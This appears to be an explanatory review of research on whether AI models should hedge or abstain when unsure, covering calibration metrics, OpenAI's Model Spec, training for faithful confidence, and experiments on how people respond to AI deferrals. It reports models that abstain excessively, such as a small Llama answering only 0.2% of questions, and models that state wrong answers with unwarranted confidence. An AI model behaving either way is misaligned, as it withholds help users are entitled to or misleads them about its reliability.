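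A hedged answer can help the expert even when it never changes their diagnosis, a benefit that would be missed by counting only correct diagnoses. Suppose each case has three possible diagnoses, and the expert and the AI make unrelated mistakes. The expert is right about 82% of the time when the hedged answer matches their own, but only 52% of the time when it differs. If a conclusive laboratory test is worth its cost whenever the chance of error is above 30%, an expert working alone should test all 40 unclear cases. With the hedged answers, they need to test only the 23 or so on which they and the AI disagree.

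### Hedging as a third path

Yona and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, that developers should not have to choose between models that make confident mistakes and models that withhold useful answers. They think models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by learning more facts, and have improved much less at recognising which facts they lack. A model that abstains therefore withholds many right answers along with the wrong ones.

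To estimate how many, they use a measure of discrimination called AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the model assigns higher confidence to a randomly picked right answer than to a randomly picked wrong one. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect discrimination is 1. In the studies they reviewed, scores on realistic factual questions clustered between 0.70 and 0.85.

Yona and colleagues then simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 390 of the 750 it would get right on 1,000 questions. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. The share falls below 5% only with an AUROC of 0.95 or higher, which they say is far above that of any method reported for questions of this kind.

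Results from real models suggest that the problem extends beyond the simulation. Zong and colleagues made models give a best guess after every abstention, to see what they had withheld. When simply told to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain, GPT-5 mini abstained on 71% of questions, withholding 88% of its errors but also 53% of its right answers. This implies that about 36% of the withheld guesses were right. For someone with no idea of the answer, a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right may be well worth having, especially if it is easy to check.

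A hedged answer gives the person a guess that an abstention would withhold. If a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, abstaining on all of them avoids about 40 errors but also withholds about 60 right answers, while hedging gives the person all 100 with a warning. Yona and colleagues suggest keeping the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states confidently, and treating a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis. They compare this to the way patients trust a doctor to distinguish a firm diagnosis from a hunch, without expecting the doctor to know everything.

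Under the new definition, the same 40 wrong answers still reach people. These errors do less harm only if readers check hedged answers or give them less weight. Yona and colleagues accept that users would need to learn to interpret expressions of doubt, so they show that hedging preserves information, but not that people will use it well.

They also consider the objection that people prefer decisive answers. They reply that the proposal covers factual questions and not creative work, and that a model could flag a single doubtful date or line of code without hedging the whole reply. This would make hedging less irritating, but it leaves open whether people would act on the flags.

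A hedge can also explain where the doubt comes from. Yona and colleagues contrast "It depends on what you meant by X", which invites the person to rephrase the question, with "I do not recall X", which gives them a reason to look it up. This is useful advice for developers, but it is not a reason to prefer hedging to abstention, because a model can also explain its doubt when it abstains.

### The case for abstention

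A hedge is only useful if people interpret it correctly, and it is much easier to misread than "I can't tell." Suppose the AI says "probably" in each of the 40 unclear cases, and the expert takes this to mean a 75% chance of being right. Since that is better than their own 65%, they follow every hedged answer and get 79 right, the same as the AI alone and 4 fewer than after abstentions. If the novice takes "probably" to mean 30%, they ignore the hedged answers and get 73 right, the same as after abstentions. Misreading a hedge can therefore leave the expert worse off than an abstention would, while the novice at worst loses the benefit of the hedge.

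An answer can also influence people who know it is doubtful. Psychologists call the influence of a number that someone has just seen "anchoring". Bailey and colleagues found that people gave a weight of 32% to advice from advisors who seemed low in quality. At that weight, someone who expects their rash to clear in 10 days, and then reads an unreliable guess of 30, will settle on about 16. Moving towards a guess can help, since averaging two independent estimates often improves accuracy. It does harm when people give the guess more weight than it deserves, and an abstention avoids this because it leaves them with no guess to move towards.

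The strongest practical reason to abstain may be that it leads people to ask someone better. The novice in the example gets only 73 right after abstentions because they decide the unclear cases alone. If they took those 40 cases to the expert instead, they would get 83 right, compared with 79 from following the hedged answers. A rational novice would also consult the expert after a hedged answer, but in practice they may not, because they already have an answer to act on. Hedging therefore looks best when people have no one better to ask. Zong and colleagues make a similar point about legal deadlines, where a wrong answer could make someone lose their claim. A friend who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably offer an answer, particularly if the deadline is close and the person can't afford a lawyer, but a corporate lawyer with no experience of such claims should not.

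Developers also have a reason to hedge even when it doesn't inform anyone, because "I may be mistaken" gives the company some protection from blame if an answer turns out to be wrong. The easiest policy is to add it to every answer. In the example, this would make the clear and unclear cases look alike. The expert's best option would then be to follow all 100 answers and get 79 right, compared with 83 under selective abstention. The faithful hedging that Yona and colleagues propose would rule this policy out.

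A developer can't use abstention in quite the same way, because a chatbot that declines every question is useless, but a model can still abstain too often. When Zong and colleagues told a small Llama model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of the questions, so it made very few mistakes but gave almost no help.

### How OpenAI has ranked the outcomes

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, a hedged answer is better than no answer only if it is right.

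According to the document, models should express doubt whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does, and should do so more explicitly when they are less certain or when a mistake could cause serious harm. This is close to the cost–loss rule, under which doubt matters when it could move someone across the threshold for taking a precaution. But the document also calls for ordinary language, without percentages unless someone asks for them. That makes the rule hard to apply, because a person who should see a doctor if their risk is above 2% can't tell whether "it might be Lyme disease" means a risk above 2%.

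The value of a hedged guess depends on the question, as some of OpenAI's examples show. One user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", which is a 32-character code that a computer calculates from the text. OpenAI approves of a reply that admits doubt and recommends a tool, and disapproves of "I believe it's" followed by a wrong code. A nearly correct code is useless, and a reader can't judge whether a code is plausible. On a hard mathematics problem, OpenAI treats a flawed solution as a minor fault if the model points out its doubtful assumption. It gives the same grade to a model that tries several approaches and admits failure, but disapproves of one that simply calls the question too hard. A reader can correct a doubtful step in a solution, so the attempt has some value even if the final number is wrong.

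When a user sends a blurred photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, OpenAI wants the model to explain that the label is unreadable and ask for the name of the medicine, rather than guess ibuprofen or say only "I can't answer that". When a model can easily get the missing information, asking for it is better than hedging or abstaining.

OpenAI has since revised the document at least twice. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On October 29 the company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of these, honesty and transparency, includes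 being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that the revision retired much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". The general commitment to expressing doubt has clearly survived, but the five-step ranking may not have, so it is safest to treat the ranking as OpenAI's policy in October 2025.

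Even as a policy, the ranking would not be enough to determine when a model should hedge, because it gives the order of the outcomes but not how much better each one is than the next. The two invented sets of scores below both follow OpenAI's order.

| Outcome | Helpful hedge | Unhelpful hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 10 | 10 |
| Hedged right answer | 8 | 4 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
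| Hedged wrong answer | −4 | −10 |
| Confident wrong answer | −12 | −12 |

With the scores in the "helpful" column, the model should abstain when its answer has less than a one-in-three chance of being right, hedge when the chance is between one in three and 80%, and answer confidently above 80%. The lower threshold is one in three because hedging beats abstaining when 8p is greater than 4(1 − p), where p is the chance that the answer is right.

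With the "unhelpful" scores, hedging is never the best choice. The model should abstain below about 55% and answer plainly above it. These scores would fit if hedges discouraged people from following many right answers but seldom stopped them from following wrong ones. Which column is more realistic depends on how closely a model's hedges match its mistakes and on how people respond to the hedges.

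## Whether models' hedges track their errors

A hedge can help people avoid a model's mistakes only if it is more common on wrong answers than on right ones. If a model writes "I think" on a fifth of its wrong answers and a fifth of its right ones, a reader who sees the phrase learns nothing about whether the answer is correct. Researchers can test this without any readers by using an answer key to check whether the model expresses less confidence when it is wrong.

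### Three scores for expressed confidence

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence (often ten groups), find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

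The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, works on single answers. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks its answers, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination.

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and get the same 70 right.

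| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Informative | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Overconfident | 100% on the same 60, 80% on the same 40 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out. The overconfident model has the worst ECE and Brier score, but it ranks its answers exactly as well as the informative one. A reader who had learned to discount its figures could therefore use them just as well as the informative model's.

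Some real calibration methods also get an ECE close to zero by flattening all the scores towards the same value, so *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) doesn't highlight the best ECE in two of its three comparisons.

The constant model's Brier score is also a useful benchmark. It equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy), or 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that scores lower must be separating right answers from wrong ones to some extent. If a model scores higher, a reader who takes its figures at face value would be better off knowing only its average accuracy.

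### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. On a multiple-choice question, its probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and "D" show how strongly it favours its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared these probabilities with the confidence that models report when asked. In four models that answered without reasoning first, the token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for reported confidence.

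Many companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities. These probabilities are also less informative when a model reasons before it answers, because it has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes one down. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens in a small reasoning model and got an ECE of 0.36. The AUROC was 0.72 on the questions the model had trained on, so the probabilities ranked the answers fairly well even though they were far too high. On other question sets, the AUROC fell to 0.60.

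Agreement across repeated samples, which Yona and colleagues used, works without access to the model's internals, but ten samples cost ten times as much.

Asking the model for a percentage takes the least computation, and with recent models it can work better than sampling. In one comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.81 for Qwen3.5 and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while agreement across ten samples had AUROCs of 0.73, 0.79 and 0.75 respectively. In two other comparisons, stated confidence did worse, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.75. Calibration varied much more between models. Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) stayed below 0.08 throughout, but Qwen3.5's ranged from 0.09 to 0.32, so a model that is well calibrated on one kind of task may not be on another.

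*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports the accuracy of a range of models and Brier scores for their stated confidence. The last column below adds the Brier score each model would get if it always stated its own average accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
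| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first three models' confidence clearly gives some indication of which of their answers are wrong. Read as literal probabilities, Gemini 2.5 Pro's percentages are no better than using one average figure for every answer, and those of the small Flash-Lite model are much worse. Larger and newer models mostly do better, though a human tester had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than any of them.

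Overconfidence does the most harm when a model claims to be nearly certain, since people are then least likely to check. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that almost all the models it tested were worst calibrated at their two highest confidence levels. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with a calibration error of only 0.008 at the highest level, and Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 0.05. Being good at a task does not make a model good at judging its own answers, since Gemini 3 performed second best on the task but had an overall expected calibration error of 0.27.

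### Hedges that nobody asked for

Most people never ask a chatbot for its confidence as a percentage, so they see only the hedges it adds on its own. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these hedges match models' errors. It tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered two versions of 142 factual questions, one complete and one missing a key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

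Two raters marked each reply as right, wrong or an abstention, and recorded whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers, about twice the rate for right ones (11.1%). Even so, hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56 (chance is 0.5).

A rough calculation shows why the AUROC was so low. If one wrong answer and one right answer are picked at random, there is a 22% chance that only the wrong one has a hedge and an 8% chance that only the right one does. In the other 70% of pairs, both or neither have a hedge, so the wording gives no reason to prefer either answer. The models hedged only a quarter of their wrong answers, which would have limited the AUROC to about 0.62 even if they had never hedged a right one. Hedging too rarely is therefore a bigger problem than hedging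 right answers.

A hedge was a moderately useful warning to readers, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with about 44% of all answers. The lack of a hedge was very little reassurance, because 40.2% of unhedged answers were also wrong.

Leaving a detail out of a question made little difference to how the models worded their answers. They asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate was 39.1% on complete questions and 52.0% on incomplete ones. They hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions and 27.3% of those to incomplete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The models mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions.

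The 75.3% figure may be too high for chatbots in general. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting. The raters put "likely" in the same category as a plain statement, so some of the "unhedged" answers contained weak hedges. Half the questions were deliberately incomplete, but the pattern was similar on the complete ones, where the models hedged 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right ones. The models also differed from one another. Gemma 4 left 60.8% of its errors unhedged, and Nemotron left 82.5%.

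The study included no proprietary models. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) included some and reports more warnings, at least on questions that have no answer. Claude mentioned the underlying problem in 69.7% of its wrong answers to such questions, GPT in 60.4%, and Phi, a small open-weight model, in 42.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 24.7%, because mentioning a flaw in the question is different from hedging an answer. They also don't show how often the models raise problems with sound questions.

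### Confidence and commitment

Kumaran argues that when a model says it is 90% confident, the figure is closer to a measure of how ready the model is to stand by its answer than to an estimate of its chance of being right.

In Kumaran's experiment, a model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that a second stage would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which meant showing the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain. Kumaran tested Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 without reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3 with reasoning. Stated confidence predicted the decision to commit or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

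That difference alone proves little. A model with well-calibrated confidence might abstain whenever that confidence is below 50%. Its confidence would then predict its abstentions perfectly but its errors less well, because answers given with 60% confidence would still be wrong 40% of the time.

To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of the truth, the remainder should have predicted nothing. It still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, where the median was 0.49. In Gemma 4, internal activity just after the model answered, before it had seen the option to abstain, also predicted whether it would abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

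The argument depends on the assumption that token probabilities are a good measure of the evidence behind an answer. This assumption is reasonable for the four models that answered directly but weaker for the reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

Stated confidence still gives some information about whether an answer is correct, and every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But if confidence percentages and abstentions both depend on how readily a model commits to an answer, they will tend to fail on the same questions. In that case, a model that commits to a wrong answer instead of abstaining will also give that answer a high percentage.

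### Whether different words mean different things

The score in *Wrong with Confidence* mostly reflects whether a hedge is present. Readers take "probably" and "possibly" to mean different things, so it also matters whether models use them differently.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed for the possibility that a model uses hedges consistently but in its own way. For example, a model might use "perhaps" when it is fairly sure, and a reader could learn that. They told 13 models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, and collected answers to 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, measuring confidence by agreement across repeated samples.

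Models' hedging phrases meant different levels of confidence on different subjects. Someone who learned what GPT-5's phrases meant on one set of questions would misjudge its confidence by an average of 11 percentage points on more questions of the same kind, and by 26 points on a different kind. For several models, a phrase such as "I think" went with higher confidence on easier sets of questions than on harder ones.

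Much of the consistency in how models ranked their phrases came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, so readers have little reason to rely on a model's choice between two hedges. Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases. With it included, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings on different sets of questions was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.27. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. One of the smallest models, Qwen3-1.7B, was an exception and kept its ranking.

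Changing how confident a model is may not change its wording. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that distillation, which trains one model on the output of another, altered models' internal confidence but not necessarily how decisive they sounded.

Some of the difficulty may lie in choosing words, even when the model has the right number. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested this by giving nine models 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as the chance of a flood. The models had to choose one of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to describe how likely the event was, and one of seven others to describe how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, and its terms were on average within 8 percentage points of the meanings that experts assign to them. The next best model scored 0.78,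 and most of the others scored much lower. All nine tended to overstate how likely the events were.

No model scored above 0.40 for describing certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Most models used "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the data. Giving them the exact summary figures did not help, which suggests that they struggled with the wording rather than the arithmetic.

The low scores are partly a product of the test, however. Models lose points for leaving terms unused, yet none of the simulated predictions was very uncertain. For an event with a 50% chance, the estimates had a standard deviation of between about 2 and 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have been a strange way to describe any of them. With a different measure of spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The likelihood result is more relevant to hedging. It shows that at least one model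 can put a known probability into suitable words, although this helps readers only if the probability is accurate.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Many companies train reasoning models by giving them a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q with each answer, and subtracted its Brier score from the reward:

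reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. Unlike the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, this scoring rewards a model for expressing doubt about an answer that turns out to be wrong.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

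The expected reward is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Under some other scoring rules, which put no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, a model could instead do better by giving an answer with no chance of being right and stating zero confidence in it.

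Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that came with several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares their method with ordinary training.

| | Ordinary reward | Reward with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
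| AUROC, same kind of question | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ECE, six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other datasets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model became almost perfectly calibrated on familiar questions and lost little accuracy. Its percentages improved less at separating right answers from wrong ones, but that gain was more useful to a reader because the ordinary model's percentages had been no better than chance at this. On unfamiliar questions, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

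Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* that this method often ends in a warning that users can't act on. They instead train models to compare good and bad reasoning, aiming to improve both their answers and their decisions about when to abstain. The objection is fair when users can't check an answer, but less so when they can get a second opinion.

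### Rewarding faithful wording

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to match their stated confidence mainly to their internal confidence, the goal that Yona and colleagues favour. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a question and gives a confidence score for each sentence.
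2. Agreement between the answers provides an estimate of the model's internal confidence, and the model earns a reward when its scores match it. It also earns rewards for being right and for being calibrated.
3. The model predicts how well its scores match. Among the answers with above-average matches, training gives more weight to those where this prediction was accurate.
4. After training, a second model turns the scores into hedges that suit the reader and the subject.

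The third step is the "metacognitive feedback" in the paper's title. On a faithfulness scale where 1 is perfect, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Converting the confidence scores into words barely reduced faithfulness. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to make them more faithful. The training used only 2,000 questions from one dataset, and the gains carried over to nine other datasets.

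The paper reports an improvement of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, meaning the same training without the third step. The 63% gain was for Qwen, whose score rose from 0.51 to 0.83. Llama already reached 0.77 with standard training, so its gain was only about 9%.

Models that described their confidence more faithfully did not always have confidence that better predicted their accuracy. Liu and colleagues also calculated a Brier score comparing internal confidence with accuracy, where lower is better. Compared with standard training, the metacognitive method improved Qwen's score from 0.26 to 0.19 but worsened Llama's from 0.20 to 0.26, even though it made Llama describe its confidence more faithfully.

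### Training against a listener, and the tests with people

Damani and colleagues did not test their model with human readers. Liu and colleagues asked people to compare the wording of their model's hedges with that of an earlier method by Eikema and colleagues. People preferred the newer wording at least 95% of the time for naturalness, helpfulness, variety and fit to the context. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the hedges helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

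An older method, *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), did undergo that test. It trained a model by having it answer trivia questions for a simulated listener. The listener was a second language model, which saw each reply with the answer blanked out and decided from the rest whether to accept it. Training favoured replies that were right and accepted, or wrong and rejected, and scored accepted wrong answers lowest. The model could therefore learn from any cue that affected the listener, including tone and detail as well as explicit hedges. The trained model was also sometimes rude, giving "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its explanation for one confident answer.

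Five people then accepted or rejected answers the model gave before and after training. The analysis excluded questions whose answers they already knew.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

People accepted far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. Their sensitivity, d′, rose from about 0.3 to 1.1, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more cautious. A good hedge should produce this pattern, but the test was small, with five people and fewer than 80 answers per model. It also used a 2023 model far weaker than current ones.

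Abstentions, rather than hedges, may account for most of the 24 wrong answers that people rejected. In a separate automatic test, the training raised the share of questions on which the model gave no answer from 0.8% to 25.3%. If the rate was similar in the human test, about 20 of the 78 replies were abstentions, and people would reject "I don't know" as an answer to a trivia question.

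## What people do when the AI declines to answer

Most evaluations of selective prediction assume, as the example of the expert and the novice did, that an abstention leaves people's own accuracy unchanged. Researchers take decisions that people made without AI, so nobody was told that an AI had declined to answer. They then add an AI's predictions for the same cases and calculate how well the pair would have done if the AI had abstained on the cases it was least sure about.

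People read meaning into an AI's abstention, and may conclude that the case is hard or that there is nothing to find. The few experiments on this suggest that an abstention can make people's own judgement better or worse, depending on the task and on what the AI shows alongside it.

### Separating the notice from the prediction

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption on photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Heat and wind often trigger the cameras, so about 70% of the pictures show no animal, and an AI can remove most of the empty ones. The researchers set their AI to defer to a person on about 1% of pictures, those with scores in a range where people were more likely to be right. They estimated that this would cut human work from about 300 hours a month to 3.

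Bondi and colleagues then recruited 198 people online to judge whether 80 of the pictures the AI had deferred on contained an animal. Each person saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers balanced the set so that the AI's predictions were right half the time. The table shows how often people were right. The two figures for a visible prediction are calculated from the averages the researchers reported.

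| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Notice that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

On average, showing the notice raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, and showing the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. People did best with the notice alone, which is an ordinary abstention. They were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than with no message, so abstaining worked better here than is usually assumed.

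Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the notice to mean that a picture was difficult, and concentrated harder. This is a guess, because they did not report how long people spent on each picture. The benefit of abstaining may also be smaller than 3.5 points. Even when people saw no message on a picture, they had practised with the AI and were seeing its notices on other pictures. They may have assumed that a picture without a notice was easy, and given it less attention than they would have with no AI at all.

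The prediction did harm because people gave more weight to it when it was wrong. On pictures that the AI got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with an average of 50.6% under the other conditions. On pictures that it got right, seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy by only 5.1 points. The pictures that the AI got wrong tended to be hard for people too, so they were close to guessing when they saw a wrong prediction, while a right one often confirmed what they already thought.

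The AI was right only half the time, which made its predictions look worse than they would in practice, but not by enough to reverse the result. If a right prediction adds 5.1 points and a wrong one subtracts 8.7, showing predictions without a notice helps only when more than 63% of them are right. This AI was right on 57.7% of all the test pictures on which it deferred.

Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, found a larger imbalance in a different task. They asked 108 people whether phrases came from someone describing a laptop or a jacket. Some phrases were clear, and others, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", could have described either. The system gave all participants correct suggestions on the clear phrases. On the ambiguous ones, it gave a third of participants correct suggestions, gave another third wrong ones, and abstained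 for the rest.

People labelled 69% of the ambiguous phrases correctly when the AI abstained, 76% when it made a correct suggestion and 42% when it made a wrong one. The 7-point gain from correct suggestions could be due to chance, but the 27-point loss from wrong ones could not. Under Chow's rule, the system should make a suggestion whenever its chance of being right is above 69%, the accuracy people reached without one. Given how people responded, however, suggestions would need to be right about 79% of the time for people to do as well as they did after an abstention. Many participants did not notice the influence, and 56% of those who saw wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not affected them.

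The experiment had no group without an AI, so it measures how a suggestion changes the effect of an abstention, not the effect of the abstention itself. The effect of a notice may also vary by task. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, reports that Hemmer and colleagues found people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI passed tasks to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so.

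### Clinicians and "the model defers to you"

In both of those tasks the AI either answered in full or not at all. A medical AI may assess several conditions at once and decline on only one of them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which causes severe shortness of breath. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

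The experiment had two stages:

1. Each clinician diagnosed and treated three patients with no AI.
2. Each then handled six more patients with an AI that scored every condition from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant that it considered the condition present. At random, 125 clinicians saw all the scores. The other 134 used a version that withheld some of them.

Clinicians saw the message "the model **defers** to you" in place of a withheld score. The scores for the other conditions stayed on the screen, so a clinician might see a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD and a deferral on pneumonia. Before using this version, clinicians had to confirm they understood that a deferral was not a prediction that the condition was absent, and that they should make their own assessment.

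Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and about 89% of those 28 were wrong. They included a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. This let them study how people react to a deferral separately from how well the AI chooses when to defer. A real system would not have the diagnoses, so it would show more wrong predictions and withhold many more correct ones.

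The table covers only the 28 predictions that the second version withheld. A missed treatment is one the patient needed but did not get, and a needless treatment is one given for a condition the patient did not have.

| | No AI | Predictions shown (mostly wrong) | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
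| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong predictions clearly did harm, lowering treatment accuracy from 62% without AI to 50%. When the AI withheld those predictions, accuracy was 55%. The remaining 7-point gap from the no-AI cases is small enough to be chance. The 5-point recovery might also be chance, since Jabbour and colleagues tested each AI group only against the no-AI cases and did not test the two AI groups against each other.

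The errors changed more clearly than overall accuracy did. When the AI deferred, needless treatments returned to almost exactly the no-AI level, but clinicians still missed 42% of the treatments patients needed. That was 11 percentage points more than without an AI, a statistically significant difference. Jabbour and colleagues argue that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one, in which case the increase that remained was in the more harmful kind of error.

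There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Jabbour and colleagues chose diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting any data, and on that measure the deferral brought clinicians back to 62%, almost the same as the 63% they achieved with no AI. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not significant. If we count each correctly identified condition as a hit and each false diagnosis as a false alarm, *d′* was about 0.9 both with no AI and after a deferral, while *c* rose from about 0.15 to 0.35. On these rough figures, clinicians were as good after a deferral as with no AI at telling who had a condition, but were more reluctant to diagnose one.

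The other reason is that every clinician treated the three no-AI patients first, so tiredness or loss of interest could have added to the missed treatments later on. The comparison between the two AI groups avoids this problem because assignment was random. Clinicians missed treatments at practically the same rate whether they saw the mostly wrong predictions (41%) or a deferral (42%). It is therefore safer to conclude that the deferral prevented needless treatments without reducing missed ones than that it caused clinicians to miss more.

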